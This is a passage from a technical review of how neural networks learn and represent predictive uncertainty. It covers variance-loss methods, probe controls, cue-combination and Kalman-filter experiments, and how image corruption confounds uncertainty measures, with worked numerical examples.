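The network began with roughly the best straight line and raised its predicted variance to match the errors. When it started to fit one part of the curve, the variance there shrank, which gave that part more weight and improved the fit further. Typical errors would be about 0.01 in the fitted part and 0.28 where the estimate is still flat. If the predicted variances match these errors, the pull on the estimate, which is the error divided by the variance, is 0.01/0.0001 = 100 in the fitted part and 0.28/0.08 = 3.5 in the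 flat part. The larger error therefore pulls about 1/28 as hard as the smaller one, whereas under squared error it would pull 28 times as hard. Seitzer and colleagues calculate that the effect was like drawing each badly fitted point with a probability of about 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000.

In the two-input task, the network can learn f(a) for noisy examples from those with little noise, provided it applies the same rule at every b. If it learns the noisy conditions separately, its estimate is again confounded with the noise. In one example, the mean is 4, the estimate starts at 0, and the predicted variance v is already correct. Each training step moves the estimate by 0.1/v of the remaining distance to the mean. After 20 steps, the estimate is 3.5 where the standard deviation is 1, but only 0.8 where it is 3. Although f(a) is the same in both conditions, the network's estimate falls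 as the noise rises, as it does under shrinkage.

The predicted variance v can also be misleading. The average gradient with respect to v is zero when v = s(b)² + (f(a) − m)², so an estimate m that is off by 2 gives v = 5 even where the true variance is 1. A probe trained to reproduce v would partly learn where the network fits badly. With artificial data, the experimenter can instead train the probe on the true s(b) and calculate how much of v comes from misfit.

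Researchers disagree about how often likelihood training harms the estimate. In Seitzer and colleagues' comparison on 12 standard datasets, squared-error training was statistically indistinguishable from the most accurate method on all 12, and likelihood training on only 5. Jordahn and colleagues generally found no such problem when they trained until the mean stopped improving. When networks estimated people's ages from photographs, for instance, the average error was 4.86 years with likelihood training and 4.88 with squared error. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that some earlier studies stopped training when the likelihood was best, before the network had learned the mean. The example with 20 steps shows how this could happen. Researchers running a probing study can check whether their own network has this problem by comparing its estimate with f(a) in every condition.

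### Separating the two gradients

Seitzer and colleagues' β-NLL multiplies each example's loss by v^β, where v is the predicted variance, and treats that factor as a constant when calculating the gradient. The gradient for the estimate m, given target y, becomes (m − y)/v^(1−β). At β = 0 this is ordinary likelihood training, and at β = 1 the estimate receives the same gradient as under squared error. They recommend β = 0.5, which divides errors by the standard deviation rather than the variance. In a task of predicting how an object slides, this reduced the typical error from 0.0192 to 0.0064, slightly below the 0.0068 of squared-error training. The examples that ordinary likelihood training had neglected mattered most in this task because they captured physical interactions between objects.

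Stirn and colleagues went further with a method they call faithful. It trains the estimate and all shared layers on squared error alone, and keeps the variance's gradient from changing the shared layers. They prove that the estimates are then exactly as accurate as those of the same network without a variance output. *CAAL* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method for atmospheric data that also trains the estimate on squared error, but lets the variance influence the shared layers with an adjustable weight λ, normally 0.1.

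The table shows these methods in the condition with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3. With a standard deviation of 1, all of them give an estimate of 3.5 after 20 steps.

| Training | Weight of an error, compared with σ = 1 | Estimate after 20 steps | Does the variance shape the shared layers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 | 3.5 | No |
| Gaussian likelihood | 1/9 | 0.8 | Yes |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 1/3 | 2.0 | Yes |
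| β-NLL, β = 1 | 1 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Faithful | 1 | 3.5 | No |
| CAAL | 1 | 3.5 | Yes, in proportion to λ |

The faithful method is appealing for practical applications but a poor choice for a probing study, because its shared layers are identical to those of a squared-error network and so are no more likely to retain b. β-NLL with β = 1 is more useful because it removes the unequal weighting of the estimate but still trains the shared layers to support a variance output. With CAAL, an experimenter could also raise λ in steps and check whether the noise becomes easier to read.

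Some other remedies create new problems for probes. In *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) try to improve predictions for rare targets, such as the ages of very old people, by multiplying the squared error by 1 + w(y)·σ̂, where w(y) is larger for rare target values and σ̂ is the predicted standard deviation. Uncertain examples therefore count for more instead of less. That makes sense if the uncertainty comes from a lack of examples, but in the two-input task it gives the noisiest targets the most influence. Because the weight also depends on y itself, the best estimate is no longer f(a) but shifts towards rarer values, generally by more when the noise is larger.

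Another approach changes what the network predicts. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) describes joint training of mean and variance as unstable and has the network predict μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²) instead. If the mean stays at 2 while σ rises from 1 to 3, the first output falls from 2 to 0.22. A linear probe on such a network may recover 1/σ² easily but σ less well, so several functions of the noise are worth trying as probe targets. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) found that ordinary likelihood training was more accurate than training with squared error, and that predicting the changed outputs could reduce accuracy when the data contained no noise.

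### Reading the variance after training

Jordahn and colleagues asked whether a network trained only on squared error already contains enough information to predict its variance. One reason to wait until after training to fit the variance is a problem they call variance overfitting. A large network can fit every training target exactly, including the noise. The error y − m is then zero, so the gradient for the variance becomes 1/(2v). This is always positive, so training pushes v towards zero.

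The effect on likelihoods can be very large. For one molecular property, likelihood training gave an average loss of 281 on new molecules, where lower is better and negative values are possible. Multiplying the predicted variances by a single constant, fitted on data left out of training, reduced the loss to −1.94. The network had often ranked the variances correctly but got their scale wrong. A probe study that reported only correlations would miss this failure.

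Their method leaves the trained network unchanged and fits a small variance model on held-out data. The model is a linear probe followed by a function that keeps its output positive:

σ²(x) = softplus(w·z(x)), with softplus(t) = log(1 + eᵗ),

where z(x) contains the activations of one layer. They fit one such probe for each layer and combine them into an equal mixture of Gaussians that share the original estimate, so the variance of the mixture is the average of the probes' variances.

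They tested the method on ten properties of small molecules, people's ages in photographs, and two tabular datasets, on house prices and song release years. It had the lowest loss on 10 of the 13 targets, even though the competing methods learned the variance during training and had their scale corrected on the same held-out data. On one of the molecular energies, it needed only 200 held-out molecules to beat them. The method also worked on UMA, a large chemistry model whose training data included 100 million molecules from a single dataset, where it reduced the loss from 0.290 with a constant variance to −1.36.

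The results for single layers are more relevant to the prediction about b. Jordahn and colleagues reasoned that training on the mean may discard directions that matter only for the variance. Linear probes on the last layers did usually perform worst. On another molecular energy, the loss was −3.10 in a middle layer and −1.16 in the last, although the latter figure had a standard error of 0.65. When they replaced the linear probe on the last layer with a small neural network with well-chosen settings, it matched the best linear probe on 10 of the 13 targets. In most cases, then, the last layer still contained the information but in a form that a linear probe could not extract. The small network failed to make up any of the difference only on one energy and the photographs, as one would expect if training had removed the information.

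This is good evidence that squared-error training does not always erase the information needed to predict variance. It is weaker evidence about noise, because the experimenters did not know the true noise level of any target. The molecular properties come from quantum-chemical calculations, so much of the variance that the probes predict is probably the network's own error, which would make it closer to difficulty than to noise in the sense of s(b). The same experiment on the two-input task would distinguish difficulty from noise, because the experimenter could subtract the misfit.

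An older method gave a different result for depth. In *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020) estimated the distribution of activations for each possible output, then used it to calculate how uncertain the output is given the activations. Their estimates of noise-related uncertainty were better in deeper layers, perhaps because the network had filtered out irrelevant information by then. But they judged the estimates by their correlation with prediction errors, so difficulty could again explain the success.

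### Controls for a variance probe

The most basic control is an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. Its layers still retain much of the information in the input. Jordahn and colleagues ran this control on one of the molecular energies, predicting the variance from various random features.

| Features used to predict the variance | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None (constant variance) | −2.85 |
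| Third layer of an untrained network, linear probe | −2.97 |
| The same layer with added random nonlinear features | −3.12 |
| Third layer of the trained network, linear probe | −3.37 |

The trained layer improved the loss by 0.52 compared with a constant variance. The untrained layer improved it by 0.12 with a linear probe and by 0.27 with the nonlinear features, so a sufficiently flexible probe could achieve about half of the improvement without any training of the network.

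The experimenter should also train a probe directly on the raw input to see how much of the result copying could explain. Jordahn and colleagues made a related check because their model adds up a contribution from each atom and so might simply predict more variance for larger molecules. The predicted variance differed among molecules of the same size and did not just rise with the number of atoms.

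Piskorz and colleagues probed Llama-2-7B for the mean and spread of its numerical predictions. For the mean, they compared the probe with simple predictors. The probe's squared error was 0.006, against 0.035 for the average of the series and 0.087 for its last value. Their main results include no such comparison for the spread, where it would be useful because the noise level varied between series and could be estimated from the numbers themselves. The standard deviation of each series might alone explain part of the probe's success at predicting the spread.

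Beyond these two controls, many values of b should share each noise level. If each noise level has only one value of b, a probe that identifies b also identifies the noise. Squaring b, as in Jordahn and colleagues' illustration, gives two values of b for each level, such as −2 and 2, and a set of switches gives more.

Let b consist of three switches, each 0 or 1. The standard deviation is 1 when an even number of switches is on and 3 when an odd number is on, so each noise level has four settings. The mean is 2a, where a is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Crossing the five means with the eight settings gives 40 conditions, and the network trains on many examples of each. The table shows how three possible signals would respond to three changes in the input.

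| Change in the input | Estimate | Number of switches on | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches 000 → 001, with a = 1 | 2 → 2 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 3 |
| a = 1 → 2, with switches 000 | 2 → 4 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| Switches 000 → 011, with a = 1 | 2 → 2 | 0 → 2 | 1 → 1 |

A unit that counts switches passes the mean-matched comparison in the first row and the variance-matched one in the second. It fails in the third row, where the setting changes but the noise does not. A linear probe on the raw switches can do no better than predict a standard deviation of 2 for every setting, because each switch is on equally often at both noise levels.

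A layer of an untrained network can contain enough random combinations of the switches for a linear probe to fit all eight settings. The experimenter should therefore leave one setting out of the probe's training (though not the network's) and test the probe on it, repeating this for each setting. A probe that relies on similarity between settings will tend to get the omitted one wrong. For example, 111 has a standard deviation of 3, but the settings that differ from it by one switch, 110, 101 and 011, all have a standard deviation of 1. A linear probe on the raw switches gets every omitted setting wrong, predicting 1 where the answer is 3 and 3 where it is 1. If the network has learned to group the settings by their noise, a probe on its later layers is much more likely to succeed.

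The experimenter can also leave out combinations of a and b, as in the earlier five-by-five grid. Leaving out one value of a for each setting removes 8 of the 40 conditions, but the probe still trains on every mean and every setting.

The experimenter also needs to check the network's estimates. If the network learned each condition separately from 100 examples, its estimates would have standard errors of 0.1 at the low noise level and 0.3 at the high one. These errors go in both directions, so they should average out across several networks trained on fresh noise. A consistent shift towards zero in the noisy conditions would not average out, and the analysis would have to control for it.

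The strength of regularization (penalties that keep a network's fit simple) can also change the outcome. *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2023) found sharp transitions between different kinds of bad solution as these penalties changed, and *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (2025) describes both sharp and gradual transitions. A result found at one regularization strength may therefore not hold at a slightly different one.

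With these controls in place, the experimenter can train two networks from the same initial weights on the same data, one with squared error and one with β-NLL at β = 1. If the probe recovers the noise of omitted settings from the later layers of the β-NLL network but not from those of the squared-error network, training on the variance is the likely cause. If the probe works equally well on both, its success did not require training on the variance.

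## Uncertainty that can be decoded and uncertainty that is represented

If a probe recovers the noise equally well from both networks, both may simply have kept a copy of the input. A layer's activations depend only on the input, so they can't contain more information about the answer than the input does, and a copy of the input contains all of it. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the brain. A sophisticated model can decode an object's category from early visual areas, although only later areas respond to the category regardless of the object's orientation.

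A later layer can make existing information easier to access. *Conditional probing* (2021) makes this point about language models and concludes that probing should not aim to measure the total amount of information. A powerful probe hides this difference in access because it can calculate the uncertainty itself from a copy of the input.

### Gain as a way to vary the uncertainty

Orhan and Ma (2017) argued in *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback* that ordinary networks come to represent uncertainty without any training on it. One of their tasks was cue combination, in which a network estimates a single quantity, such as an object's position, from two noisy cues. Each cue was the simulated activity of 50 neurons. A neuron's expected spike count was highest when the object was at the neuron's preferred position and fell off on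 either side along a bell curve, and its actual count varied randomly around the expected one. The network had 200 hidden units and learned only from the squared error of its estimates.

The experimenters varied each cue's reliability through its gain, a number that multiplies the expected spikes of all 50 neurons. To see why this changes the uncertainty, suppose the bell curves have width w, the preferred positions φᵢ are evenly spaced, and every position is equally likely beforehand. Each spike then works like one reading of the kitchen scale, with value φᵢ and standard deviation w. If neuron i fires rᵢ spikes, the ideal observer's distribution has

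mean = Σ rᵢφᵢ / Σ rᵢ and variance = w² / Σ rᵢ.

The gain therefore controls the amount of evidence. In this example, w² is 60.

| | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower gain | 10 spikes, average position 4 | 30 spikes, average position 8 | 7 | 1.5 |
| Double the gain | 20 spikes, average position 4 | 60 spikes, average position 8 | 7 | 0.75 |

The estimate is (10·4 + 30·8)/40 = 7, whereas equal weights would give 6. Doubling both cues' spikes halves the variance without changing the estimate, so the two rows form a mean-matched comparison. With random spikes, this holds only approximately. The formula also fails when there are few spikes and the possible positions are bounded, because the estimate then shifts towards the middle of the range, so Orhan and Ma calculated the ideal answers numerically.

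Gain is also a form of stimulus strength. The variance depends only on the total number of spikes, so a unit that sums the input tracks the uncertainty perfectly, with higher activity corresponding to lower uncertainty.

Orhan and Ma used all 25 pairs of the gains 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25. The networks came close to the ideal observer, and did much better than a model that decoded each cue optimally but always weighted the two equally. Networks trained on only two pairs, with both gains at 0.25 or both at 1.25, also generalised well to all 25. In a separate test with higher gains, a network trained on just 50 examples, all with equal gains, had a typical error 10.9 percent above the ideal observer's. It still correctly adjusted the weight it gave each cue as the ratio of the gains varied 25-fold.

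In one variation, a weaker stimulus lowered the neurons' peak responses but raised their background firing, which kept the population's average response constant. The networks' estimates were still nearly optimal, so the networks can't have inferred reliability from total activity alone. However, the analysis of how hidden units encode uncertainty covers only the experiments in which gain multiplied the whole response.

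### A hidden layer reused with a third cue

To combine the cues in the table, a network needs their relative reliability, which is 1 to 3 in both rows. It doesn't need the total number of spikes, 40 or 80, because the estimate is 7 in both cases. A network trained only on the estimate could therefore discard the total, which is needed to compute the variance.

Orhan and Ma tested whether the trained hidden layer had retained information about the uncertainty. They froze that layer, connected it to a larger network that also received a third cue, and trained only the rest of the network. Suppose the third cue has 40 spikes with an average position of 10. The ideal estimate is (40·7 + 40·10)/80 = 8.5 in the first row and (80·7 + 40·10)/120 = 8 in the second. If the hidden layer had kept only the number 7, the larger network could not produce both answers. The enlarged networks were nearly optimal,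 so the hidden layer must have retained information about the uncertainty.

The test also worked with a hidden layer from a different task, coordinate transformation. In this task, the network adds the position of the eyes to an object's position relative to the eyes to get the object's position relative to the head. The rule for combining the two positions does not depend on which is more reliable, so information about reliability was even less useful for this task.

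In the coordinate-transformation network, fewer hidden units were active at higher gain, but the active ones responded more strongly. Across trials, the average input had a correlation of 0.81 with the sparsity of hidden activity but only 0.09 with average hidden activity. An experimenter who looked for uncertainty in average activity would have missed it. In another task, where the network judged whether two signals had the same cause, average hidden activity did follow the gain.

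Orhan and Ma concluded that probabilistic inference emerges naturally in such networks, but they also gave a reason for doubt: even a small number of random projections can preserve most of the information in an input. Kalburge and Lengyel go further and point out that a hidden layer that simply copies both cues would pass the three-cue test just as well, because the copy includes every spike and the newly trained connections can learn the weights. They use the term "readout fallacy" for inferring from such a success that the layer itself performs Bayesian computation.

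### Sufficiency and minimality

Kalburge and Lengyel therefore test whether a layer is sufficient and minimal with respect to the posterior, the ideal observer's distribution over the answer after seeing the input. A layer is sufficient if it is as informative about the posterior as the input is, and minimal if it keeps no more information about the input than the posterior requires. Both can be stated using mutual information, I, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. Sufficiency means that I(r; p) = I(X; p), where X is the input, r is the layer and p is the posterior. Minimality means that I(X; r) is as small as sufficiency allows. A layer that copies the input is sufficient but almost never minimal.

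*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example with a coin of unknown bias. The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead to the same prediction, so an ideal observer is in the same state after both. A recurrent network updates its activations with every input, so it may predict as well as the ideal observer but be in a different state after each sequence, since training does not penalise it for retaining the order of the flips.

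Mutual information is hard to estimate in networks, so Kalburge and Lengyel measure how well probes perform instead. They train a posterior probe with 512 hidden units to reproduce the whole posterior, divided into 209 to 300 bins, and an input probe to reconstruct the original input from the same activations. If a layer represents the posterior in the strong sense, the posterior probe should succeed and the input probe should fail.

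They repeated the cue combination and coordinate transformation tasks with Orhan and Ma's five gains, but trained some networks on only some of these gains. The interpolation condition used gains of 0.25 and 1.25 for training. The extrapolation condition used 0.25 and 0.5, so the other gains were all higher than those used in training.

Their third task was Kalman filtering, in which a network tracks a changing quantity z from noisy readings x:

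zₜ = 0.75·zₜ₋₁ + noise with variance 0.5, xₜ = zₜ + noise with variance ν.

The reading noise ν was 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 or 1.25 and stayed constant within each sequence of 40 readings. The network had 13 recurrent units and had to infer ν from the readings. If P is the variance of the previous estimate, the variance before the next reading is M = 0.75²·P + 0.5, and an ideal filter that knows ν gives that reading a weight of M/(M + ν). After several readings, the weight settles at 0.71 for the lowest noise and 0.38 for the highest.

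### Three comparisons

Kalburge and Lengyel compared the trained networks with three benchmarks:

- a copying network, whose hidden layer contains the input itself (or the last 13 readings, in the Kalman task);
- a probabilistic network, whose hidden activity they constructed from the logarithm of the posterior;
- a fixed-width model, which has the exact mean of every posterior but assumes the same variance each time.

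The fixed-width model matters most for separating uncertainty from the estimate, because a probe can come close to the full posterior just by getting the mean right. Suppose half the posteriors have a variance of 1 and half have a variance of 4, and the answers as a whole follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 100. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the mismatch between two distributions, averages 1.96 for a model that always gives that overall distribution and 0.11 for a model with the right means and a constant variance of 2.5. The second model therefore achieves 94 percent of the possible improvement while ignoring every difference in uncertainty.

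Kalburge and Lengyel derive the constant variance as the harmonic mean of the true variances, which is 1.6 in this example. But that value minimises the divergence in the opposite direction from the one they used to train the probes. The best constant for the training direction is the ordinary mean, 2.5, so the exact position of their fixed-width benchmark is open to question.

### What the trained networks kept

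The networks estimated well in all three tasks, with slightly lower accuracy in the extrapolation condition. In cue combination and coordinate transformation, the posterior probe performed satisfactorily. But the input probe could generally reconstruct the input about as well from these networks as from the copying network, so training had rearranged the input without discarding much of it.

Cue combination in the extrapolation condition was different. The posterior was easy to decode from the hidden layer early in training, but the layer gradually lost information, and by the end the network matched the fixed-width model. *Probabilistic representations fail to emerge in task-optimized neural networks* (2025), an earlier version of the work, also reports that networks in this condition did not consistently beat the fixed-width benchmark.

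This outcome makes sense because the training loss scores only the estimate, so the most compact code for the task is the estimate alone. Compression is evidence that the network represents uncertainty only if the posterior can still be decoded from the compressed code.

The Kalman networks failed in another way. They discarded some older readings, but much less than an ideal filter would. The posterior was also much harder to decode from them than from the copying or probabilistic networks, and became harder to decode with training. Reducing the hidden layer to five units did not produce a more compact code for uncertainty. Shrinking the cue-combination networks to as few as six units also reduced accuracy without producing such a code, although four numbers would have been enough to specify the posterior.

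The Kalman networks could track well with such a poor record of uncertainty because the task hardly requires one. A filter that ignored the noise and gave every new reading a weight of 0.5 would have a typical error, over the five noise levels, only about 3 percent above that of an ideal filter that knows ν. Nearly optimal estimates in this task are therefore weak evidence that a network tracks its uncertainty at all. Cue combination is a better test of this, because Orhan and Ma's equal-weight model did much worse than the networks.

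### Does minimality ask too much?

A layer that represents uncertainty may also usefully keep more information than the posterior. Similarly, someone who has averaged several readings of a letter's weight and worked out the uncertainty might also remember the individual readings, in case the scale turns out to have slipped during the third one.

For language models, the strict requirement is probably impossible to meet. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely produce different last-token activations in standard transformer language models. They also compared billions of pairs of prompts in six models and found no two prompts with the same activations. So the last token's activations in principle identify the whole prompt, however well the model represents uncertainty. A probe of limited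 size may still fail to recover the prompt, but then how minimal a representation is depends on the probe.

Kalburge and Lengyel give two replies to the general objection. They apply minimality only to a particular circuit, not to a whole brain or pathway, since early stages such as the eye ought to preserve their input. They also accept the weak form of representation described earlier, which requires only that a linear decoder can extract the posterior. For example, a layer that contains the average of the scale readings and the variance of that average could meet this requirement even if it also contains the individual readings.

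The linear criterion answers the objection, but it can be too easy to meet. In cue combination, the logarithm of the posterior is a weighted sum of the spike counts plus a constant, so a linear probe can extract it from the raw input and the copying network meets the criterion. Coordinate transformation is more informative because the copying network does worse than the probabilistic one on that task. The trained networks fell between the two. However, the gap between their linear and nonlinear probes did not differ significantly from the gap in untrained networks, so there is no clear sign that training made the posterior easier to read. The Kalman task provided little evidence of even a weak representation.

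For networks that must keep their input, a fair standard would be that a linear probe should recover the uncertainty better from the trained layer than from the raw input or an untrained layer, as in the regression controls. It then matters less whether the input can also be recovered.

There is still some evidence that compact codes are useful. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) trained recurrent networks on decision tasks, either from reward alone or with an added objective of predicting what would happen next. In one task, the network had to find a treasure behind one of two doors and avoid a tiger behind the other, and could first listen for the tiger for a small penalty. The researchers trained one map from the network's states to the ideal observer's beliefs and another from the beliefs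 to the states. The second map works well only if the states contain little besides the beliefs.

Both kinds of training often led to nearly optimal choices, but the networks with the predictive objective had states much closer to the ideal beliefs. They also adapted better when the reliability of listening rose from 0.7 to 0.8 without retraining, with an average return of −15.9, against −25.6 for networks trained on reward alone. The two groups differed in their whole training objective, so we can't attribute the better result to the compact code alone. The copying problem also appeared in a simpler task, where the first map worked well even for untrained recurrent layers, which had kept a detailed record of the past.

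### What intervention would add

Even a minimal code could be one that the network never uses. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that later layers may be unable to use information that a probe can decode, especially if the probe is more complex than the network. Restricting the probe to what the network itself could compute gives only an upper limit on the information that the network actually extracts, according to *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022). Pohl and colleagues therefore recommend changing the neural response directly while keeping the stimulus and the task the same.

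The third-cue test showed that the information was usable, but it is not an intervention of this kind, because Orhan and Ma trained new connections to read the hidden layer. In the original two-cue network, the answer is 7 whether the total is 40 or 80 spikes, so there is no reason to expect that changing a signal of the total would affect the output. In the enlarged network, the same change should move the answer from 8.5 to 8.

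The Kalman task allows a more revealing test because an ideal filter uses the uncertainty of one estimate to calculate the next. A unit that is more active in noisy sequences could be following either the noise in the readings, ν, or the variance of the estimate, P, which rises with ν. An experimenter could take the unit's activation from a sequence with the highest noise, insert it into one with the lowest, and measure how much weight the network gives the next reading. The table gives the ideal weights.

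| Taken from the noisy sequence | P | ν | Weight of the next reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Variance of the estimate only | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Noise in the readings only | 0.18 | 1.25 | 0.32 |
| Both | 0.48 | 1.25 | 0.38 |

The network should rely slightly more on the next reading if the unit carries the uncertainty of the estimate, but less than half as much on it if the unit carries the noise. Changing ν in the input cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it changes both the uncertainty of the estimate and the noise.

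*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) applies a similar method to transformers that learned to predict sequences produced by interacting agents. The experimenters located the part of the activations that encoded beliefs about each agent, then replaced it with the corresponding part from another sequence. Measured against an ideal Bayesian observer, the altered model predicted the other sequence's next token almost as well as the unaltered model predicted its own sequence's. This is good evidence that the model uses those beliefs. However, the swap replaced whole beliefs, so it does not isolate their uncertainty. To isolate it, the two sequences would need to have the same estimate.

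Interventions also have the powerful-probe problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if an experimenter can use any nonlinear map to decide which activations to swap, almost any network can appear to carry out any algorithm. Their maps achieved a perfect score with randomly initialised language models on a task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence.

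Restricting the experimenter to a single direction helps, but choosing that direction for its effect can still mislead. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) shows how this can happen. Suppose a later component reads only the first coordinate of a layer, and two inputs produce states that differ only in the second coordinate, by 1. Swapping the whole state has no effect on that component. But swapping only the part along the diagonal between the two axes changes the first coordinate by 0.5, because the diagonal combines the coordinate that differs with the one the component reads. The experimenter should therefore also swap the whole state. If the whole swap has no effect and the partial one does, the chosen direction may have created the effect.

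## Why corrupting an image changes more than uncertainty

Experimenters more often alter a network's input than its activations. With images, they typically add noise or blur and look for signals that rise. They reason that noise makes an image uncertain, so a signal that rises with noise must reflect uncertainty. *Model-Agnostic Dynamic Feature Selection with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies this argument to tables of numbers. It adds strong Gaussian noise to half of the columns and takes the resulting rise in its measure of epistemic uncertainty as confirmation that the measure works. *GEM-FI* (2026) scores uncertainty measures by how well they distinguish corrupted images from clean ones, although it describes the corruptions as preserving the class. A simple corruption detector would get a perfect score on this test, even though a measure of uncertainty about the class should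 not rise when the class is still obvious.

### What noise, blur and low contrast change

Corrupting an image can reduce the evidence for its class, which is the effect the experimenter wants. It also changes the image's statistics, its distance from the training data, and the size of the activations inside the network.

Different corruptions can change image statistics in opposite directions. For example, a row of six pixels with brightness values 100, 100, 100, 160, 160 and 160 forms an edge between a dark area and a bright one. The table shows the effect on this row of halving the contrast, blurring (replacing each inner pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours) and adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 20.

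| Image | Standard deviation of brightness | Average squared step between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 720 |
| Half the contrast | 15 | 180 |
| Blur | 25 | 240 |
| Noise | about 35 | 1,520 |

A unit that responds to fine variation in brightness would become more active with noise and less active with blur, whatever happened to the uncertainty. Corrupting an image may also leave the uncertainty unchanged. An observer who knows that the contrast has been halved can double it again, losing information only through rounding and any noise already in the image.

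Noise can also move an image far from the training data. Inoshita and Ueno (2026) measured this for photographs of faces in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*. On their squared-distance scale, strongly noisy copies were 231 units from the originals, while a different collection of face photographs was only 111 units away. A signal that rises with noise may therefore be responding to the image's unfamiliarity.

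### Drift towards a constant answer

Unfamiliar images also move the estimate. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets of images and text and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs. They measured unfamiliarity by how easily a small classifier could tell the test inputs from the training inputs. As it grew, the predictions became more alike and moved towards the best answer that a network could give without looking at the input. That answer is the constant c that minimises the average training loss,

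(1/N) Σᵢ L(c, yᵢ),

where L is the loss and yᵢ are the N training targets. Its value depends on the loss:

- In ordinary classification, it consists of the shares of the classes in the training data.
- In regression with a Gaussian likelihood, it is the mean and variance of all the training targets.
- Some of the networks predicted a reward of +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the constant is 0.1·1 + 0.9·(−4) = −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so a network that reverts to it abstains.

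Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to shrinking activations. Each layer multiplies its input activations h by weights W and adds constants called biases. The weights respond mainly to the patterns of activation that training images produce. An unfamiliar image produces activations that lie partly outside those patterns, so W·h is smaller, and this shrinkage accumulates from layer to layer. The biases don't depend on the image, so they come to dominate the output. When the researchers calculated a network's output with the activations near its end set to zero, the result was close to the constant answer.

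Suppose 80 percent of a network's training photographs show cats and 20 percent show dogs. If c is the size of the last layer's activations relative to those for a clean image, the network's log odds for "dog" are 5c + log(0.2/0.8) for a typical dog and −5c + log(0.2/0.8) for a typical cat.

| Activation size, c | Dog photo: probability of "dog" | Dog photo: entropy (bits) | Cat photo: probability of "dog" | Cat photo: entropy (bits) |
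|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.72 |

As the activations shrink, the network's answer for the dog changes to "cat", and its entropy rises and then falls. For the cat, the entropy only rises. No part of this network measures how uncertain the photograph is, but a unit whose activation fell as c fell would look like a certainty signal in both columns.

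The drift resembles the Gaussian shrinkage described earlier, but the noise level determines that shrinkage, whereas the drift depends on how much of the input the weights let through. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) therefore describes the constant as a default, taken from the training data, that the network uses instead of the rule it was supposed to learn.

Smaller outputs alone would flatten class probabilities, so Kang and colleagues also looked at networks with a separate output for the variance. The predicted variance rose as inputs became less familiar, which fits a return to the default rather than a general weakening of outputs. If the people in a training set had an average age of 35 with a standard deviation of 20, the prediction for a 70-year-old could drift from 70 ± 5 to 35 ± 20 as the photograph is corrupted. For a small child, the estimate would rise. The estimate would stay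 the same only for people of about 35, so their photographs are the best material for a mean-matched comparison.

Later work has shown where the drift applies. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) contains a proof for tabular foundation models, which receive a table of labelled examples and predict the label of a new row. The proof assumes that when a row is far from all the examples, the model gives every example nearly the same weight. The model then computes the same average whatever the row contains, so it makes the same prediction for all such rows. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool a network. *Exactness at Inference* adds that some networks extend their last linear trend, so their outputs keep growing. Layers that limit the size of activations prevent this, as does requiring the outputs to be probabilities.

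### Noise that lowers measured uncertainty

A drift towards the class shares would usually raise the entropy of a confident prediction, but other networks become more certain when an image gets worse. In *Uncertainty-Aware Wildfire Smoke Density Classification from Satellite Imagery*, Chodavarapu (2026) trained a network to label satellite images as light, moderate or heavy smoke. The network gives each class a number αₖ above 1 that measures the evidence for it. If S is the sum of the three numbers, the class probabilities are αₖ/S and the epistemic uncertainty, called vacuity, is 3/S.

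| Image | Accuracy | Average vacuity |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.1% | 0.074 |
| Mild blur | 89.4% | 0.111 |
| Strong blur | 87.9% | 0.130 |
| Mild noise | 47.3% | 0.049 |
| Strong noise | 45.3% | 0.044 |
| Mild cloud | 43.7% | 0.032 |
| Strong cloud | 44.6% | 0.043 |

Only blur made uncertainty rise steadily as image quality degraded, although the paper's abstract describes this as the general pattern. Blur barely changed the accuracy. Noise and cloud roughly halved it, yet measured uncertainty fell. Vacuity was 0.074 for the clean images and 0.049 for the noisy ones, corresponding to a total S of about 40 and 62, so the network assigned about 50% more evidence to the noisy images.

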